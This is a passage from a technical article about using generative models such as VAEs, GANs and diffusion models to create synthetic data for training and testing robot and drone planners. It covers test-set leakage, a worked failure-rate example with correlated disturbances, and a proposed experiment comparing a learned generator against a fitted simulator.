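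The study concerns training, not validation, and all its flights were simulated, so its implication for testing is indirect, though serious. The synthetic flights had passed expert review, yet they differed enough from the pilot's that training on them made an accurate network worse. The team could measure this because it had held back 30 percent of the pilot's recordings for testing. If it had tested on flights from the VAE instead, the networks trained on such flights would probably have scored better, and the most accurate network might have scored worse because it matched the pilot.

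Xu and colleagues used both a sound design and a weak one. In the sound one, none of the GAN's training data came from the five test houses. In the weak one, a small trial on a physical robot, they copied two difficult places into the simulator, trained the controller further in the copies, and then timed the robot in the same two places. Its time fell from 18.5 to 11.3 seconds in one and from 38.4 to 15.6 seconds in the other. The trial shows that the extra training carried over to the real places, but not that the controller would do better anywhere else.

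Using separate generators to train and test the planner only partly solves the problem. If both learn from the same 25 recordings, both miss the same hazards, although a VAE and a diffusion model may distort the data differently. Dividing the recordings leaves each generator only 12 or 13. With so few recordings, the team may do better to train the planner on simulated data and use the generator only for testing, or to reserve some recordings for a final test.

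### The case for an imperfect generator

Defenders of these methods can reply that engineers without a generator must specify the random disturbances themselves, and that a bad guess may make a test more misleading than a flawed generator would.

Suppose three disturbances add up before the drone reaches the pass. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and gusts cluster, so that successive disturbances have a correlation of 0.7 and the first and third have a correlation of 0.49. Their sum has a standard deviation of 2.6. An engineer who guesses the strength correctly but assumes that the disturbances are independent gets 1.7. If the planner fails whenever the sum exceeds 4, the failure rates are:

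| Source of the disturbances | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Reality | 6.2% |
| Simulator with independent disturbances | 1.0% |
| Generator that learned the clustering but lost 20% of the variance | 4.3% |

The generator overstates the planner's safety, but by much less than the simulator does. Bapat and colleagues argue similarly from their linear systems, where the split VAE learned from uniformly distributed noise without assuming its form.

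That experiment is a weak test of the claim because each trajectory accumulates noise over 1,000 steps, and the sum of many small independent disturbances is close to normal whatever their individual distribution. The observed data had a kurtosis between 2.6 and 3.1 on all three axes of every system, near the normal distribution's 3. A simulator with normal noise of the right strength would probably have matched these data well, but Bapat and colleagues compared the split VAE only with a plain VAE.

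The lander study does not settle the matter either, because its simplified simulator left out the wind and nobody had tried to guess it.

Engineers who know the equation of motion can also measure the disturbances in the recordings instead of guessing. Twenty-five recordings with three steps each contain 50 pairs of successive disturbances, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.07. If the strength of the disturbances is right, a correlation error of that size in either direction gives a failure rate between 5.6 and 6.9 percent, closer to the true rate than the generator's rate in the example.

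The generator is therefore most useful for disturbances that engineers can't describe with a few numbers, such as smoke that swirls differently behind every ridge. It would also help when the equation is uncertain, since the differences between predictions and recordings then mix noise with errors in the physics. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could train a split VRNN on 25 of the Worcester group's 500 hazards, fit a simulator's noise to the same 25, and measure which one gives a planner a failure rate closer to its rate on the other 475.
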